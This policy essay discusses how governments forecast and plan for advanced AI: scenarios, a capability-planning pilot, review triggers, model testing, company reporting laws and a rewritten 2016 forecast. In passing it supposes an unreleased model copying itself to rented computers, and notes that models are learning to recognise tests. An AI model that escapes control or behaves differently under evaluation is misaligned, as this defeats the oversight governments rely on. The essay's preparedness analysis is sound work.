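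Scenarios can still be useful even if they don't predict the future. For example, a ministry could test a plan to retrain office workers against each of the five futures and find that it fails in two. The office reports that departments have used the scenarios widely, which shows demand but doesn't show that decisions improved. The best experimental evidence is indirect and comes from the forecasting tournament. In its first year, one group learned to question assumptions and think through best and worst cases, and its forecasts improved by 11 percent, about as much as those of the group trained in probability.

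Scenarios may also let officials avoid committing themselves. The British document describes its stories as "not predictions", but its key findings include several predictions, such as that a few companies will probably still dominate the most advanced AI towards 2030. It gives no numerical probability for any of them. The 2016 documents had the same fault, which would be easy to fix, because officials could check the claim about dominance by counting the companies with leading models on a fixed date.

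### From scenarios to things a government must be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues object that scenarios describe possible worlds but not what the government would have to do in them. Their proposal borrows from defence planning. If an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers, for example, officials need to know who would notice, which agency would take charge and who could legally order the computers shut down. Officials can answer those questions without knowing how likely the event is.

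The method starts with 28 crisis scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. It sets them against 65 capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" and "models". For each pair, a rater answers these questions:

1. Does the capability meet a need in this scenario?
2. Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
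3. Would the response fail without it?
4. How much would it help, from 1 to 3?
5. How much harm would it do to others, from 1 to 3?

Officials can then apply whatever rule they like. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is relevant and scores at least 2 for help and no more than 2 for harm. A government that worries mostly about extinction can count only the worst scenarios.

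Mengesha and colleagues tried this on 13 of the 65 capabilities. Two capabilities, getting institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under nearly every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Under it, getting institutions moving was decisive in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing AI already in use was decisive in 32 percent. Twelve of the 13 capabilities generally needed advance preparation.

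Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once. If each of the 12 independently had a 90 percent chance of being ready, all of them would be ready only 28 percent of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28), so a government that is good at most things could still fail.

The pilot mainly demonstrates the method. The researchers rated the capabilities themselves, at most twice each, and say they consider the results tentative. The choice of scenarios also affects the ranking. When the US government made a similar list in the 2000s, 12 of its 15 planning scenarios were about terrorism, and the capabilities it listed were also skewed toward terrorism.

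### Update dates and triggers

The first British scenarios also show how quickly a document about AI goes stale. The office wrote them in 2023, dated them January 2024 and published them in April 2025. According to their successor, the longest software task that a leading model could finish about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. If something doubles every *d* months, then over a delay of *T* months it grows by a factor of

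2^(*T*/*d*)

At that pace, a 15-month delay means a roughly thirtyfold change. Even a fast process can fall behind. The review by Bengio and colleagues, published in February 2026, gave a figure of just over two hours for the same kind of measure.

Updating the plan every year on a fixed date is a reasonable minimum, because officials then don't need permission to reopen it. Annual updates won't be enough if AI advances quickly, so a plan also needs triggers that force an early review. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first is much easier to check, because the second would require someone to define what counts as half of the research process and then get the companies to measure it.

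Mengesha and colleagues warn that people may disagree about whether AI has crossed a threshold, which can block action. AI companies have published their own thresholds, but these differ between companies, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has reached one. A government trigger therefore needs a named body to decide whether the threshold has been crossed, and a default if that body cannot agree. Most of the evidence that triggers work comes from fields such as Dutch flood planning, where anyone can check the water level.

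### Testing models and seeing company data

A government that waits for published research now learns about the best models late, if at all. It can test them itself, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. The institute also hires outside help; DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) is a notice of a contract for research on models' ability to hack and to work without supervision. The institute then helped write the 2026 scenarios, so people who had tested recent models contributed to the government's thinking about 2030.

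Testing shows what a model can do today but reveals little about next year's models, and it is becoming less reliable as models learn to recognise tests. Data on the rate of progress inside companies may be more useful for forecasting. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best example so far, because public papers could not have shown how fast the company's models were improving. METR needed Anthropic's permission and had to accept its redactions, but a government could require such access by law.

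Mengesha and colleagues list three new reporting requirements for companies: the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, in force since August 2026; a California law, in force since January 2026; and a New York law that starts in January 2027. They point out that each law relies on an agency being able to trace, contain and repair whatever a company reports. The laws mainly cover safety plans and incidents, and none provides a regular measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, which Sarma and colleagues consider the most important early sign of a sudden jump. They doubt that any company will publish this measure unilaterally, since doing so could help rivals or invite regulation.

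### The 2016 sentence, rewritten

In 2016, the White House wrote that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". Using the remedies above, officials could have replaced that sentence with four forecasts dated 12 October 2016.

| Forecast | Probability | Who settles it | First review | Decision tied to it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2019, one network holds the best published score on ten language tests, with only light retraining for each | 20% | NIST, from published papers | January 2018, then yearly | If it happens, survey experts again within 90 days and fund shared computing power | Yes, October 2018 (BERT) |
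| By June 2024, software writes simple Python programs on request | 50% | NIST, using secret problems | January 2020 | If it happens, redo the forecasts of which jobs are at risk | Yes, 2021 |
| By October 2026, a machine matches an ordinary adult in every broad class of mental task | 11% | Five named outside experts | January 2019 | If the probability passes 15%, write emergency plans | No |
| The same by October 2036 | 22% | The same experts | January 2019 | If the probability passes 35%, require model testing and protection of weights | Not yet due |

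The last three probabilities come from the summer 2016 survey of AI researchers. The White House could not have read its results that October, but it could have asked the same questions. The same straight line gives 22 percent for twenty years and 11 percent for ten. These figures may be too low, because the researchers were judging a harder standard than matching an ordinary adult's mental abilities.

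The 20 percent is only a guess, and that question is much easier to think of after BERT than before it. Officials in 2016 might well have chosen a worse question.

On the simple Brier scale, the first three forecasts score 0.64, 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.30, which is slightly worse than forecasting 50 percent every time. The bad score on the first would still have been useful, because BERT appeared in October 2018 and the experts would have discussed it at the January 2019 review, five months before the White House published its updated plan.

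The decisions about general AI itself depend on a change in its probability, because emergency plans are no use if officials start writing them after it arrives. The government therefore needs to fix in advance whose probability counts. Officials who had learned nothing since 2016 except that general AI had not arrived would now put the chance of it arriving in the next ten years at (22 − 11)/(100 − 11), or about 12 percent. Prediction markets with central estimates in the 2030s would probably have passed the 35 percent trigger by now, but the large survey of researchers, with its median of 2047, might not have.

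### Three doubts

Long-range forecasts may stay poor whatever governments do. The gains in the American tournament came from questions that closed within months, so a government could improve its one-year forecasts every year and still be wrong about 2040. The rewritten forecasts partly avoid this problem because the near-term ones lead to decisions of their own. For the long-term ones, officials can honestly offer only a wide range and a date to review it.

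Officials may also ignore good forecasts, and the evidence for this is stronger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* accepts that earlier US government efforts failed largely because of internal politics, but still wants the government to try again. It adds that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to settle over ones that mattered to policy, and proposes that the people who will use the forecasts help write the questions. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, by a former British Treasury adviser, similarly complains that forecasters spend weeks on exact definitions while senior officials often do not know which risks they should be looking at.

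*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* goes further and compares forecasting to blockchain, as a tool whose supporters are still looking for a problem it can solve. The closed platforms make that comparison hard to dismiss. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes fitting forecasts into methods that analysts already use. Sarma and colleagues propose asking conditional questions, since a minister who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a new law would change that chance. Both ideas are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that either gets officials to use forecasts more.

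The third doubt is that flexible policy may be worth more than accuracy. A forecast is useful only if it could change a decision. Suppose a response team costs $20 million a year and would save $500 million if a serious AI incident happened that year. The team is worth hiring if the chance of an incident is above 4 percent. If every expert's estimate is between 10 and 60 percent, the government should hire the team without waiting for a better forecast. But suppose another programme costs $5 billion and would save $20 billion if an incident happened. That programme is worth funding only if the chance is above 25 percent, and a better forecast could change the decision because the experts' estimates fall on both sides of that figure.

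The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues partly supports this doubt, because the same few capabilities came first under most rules. A government could begin with those while the argument about dates continues. But by design, the method does not address when to invest in the rest, and giving every scenario equal weight is a rough guess about likelihood.

### What recent plans have adopted

The main national plans of 2025 look much like the old ones. *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 calls on a government centre to test leading models for national security risks, but it does not seem to give a probability for any future AI capability. Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 sets a target of expanding public computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027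 and 90 percent by 2030, but does not clearly define adoption. Governments have mostly adopted the remedies through other documents and bodies.

| Remedy | Closest official example in 2025 or 2026 | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities with dates and rules | None in the three plans above | Everything |
| Publishing the spread of opinion | The international review by Bengio and colleagues | A link to any country's plan |
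| Scenarios | The British set of June 2026 | A list of what the government must be able to do |
| Capability planning | Britain's 2026 assessment of 23 emergency capabilities | AI scenarios, and an owner for them |
| Fixed updates and triggers | Britain replaced its scenarios after 14 months | A date for the next set |
| Direct testing | British and American government testers | Legal power to test every leading model |
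| Company data | Reporting laws in California and the EU | Regular figures on the pace of research |

Britain could fill the first gap cheaply. It has five scenarios without probabilities, and it has run a forecasting platform on which officials answered questions about AI. It could pick ten measurable ways in which "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off" would differ by the end of 2027, ask the forecasters about them, and publish the answers with the next set of scenarios.
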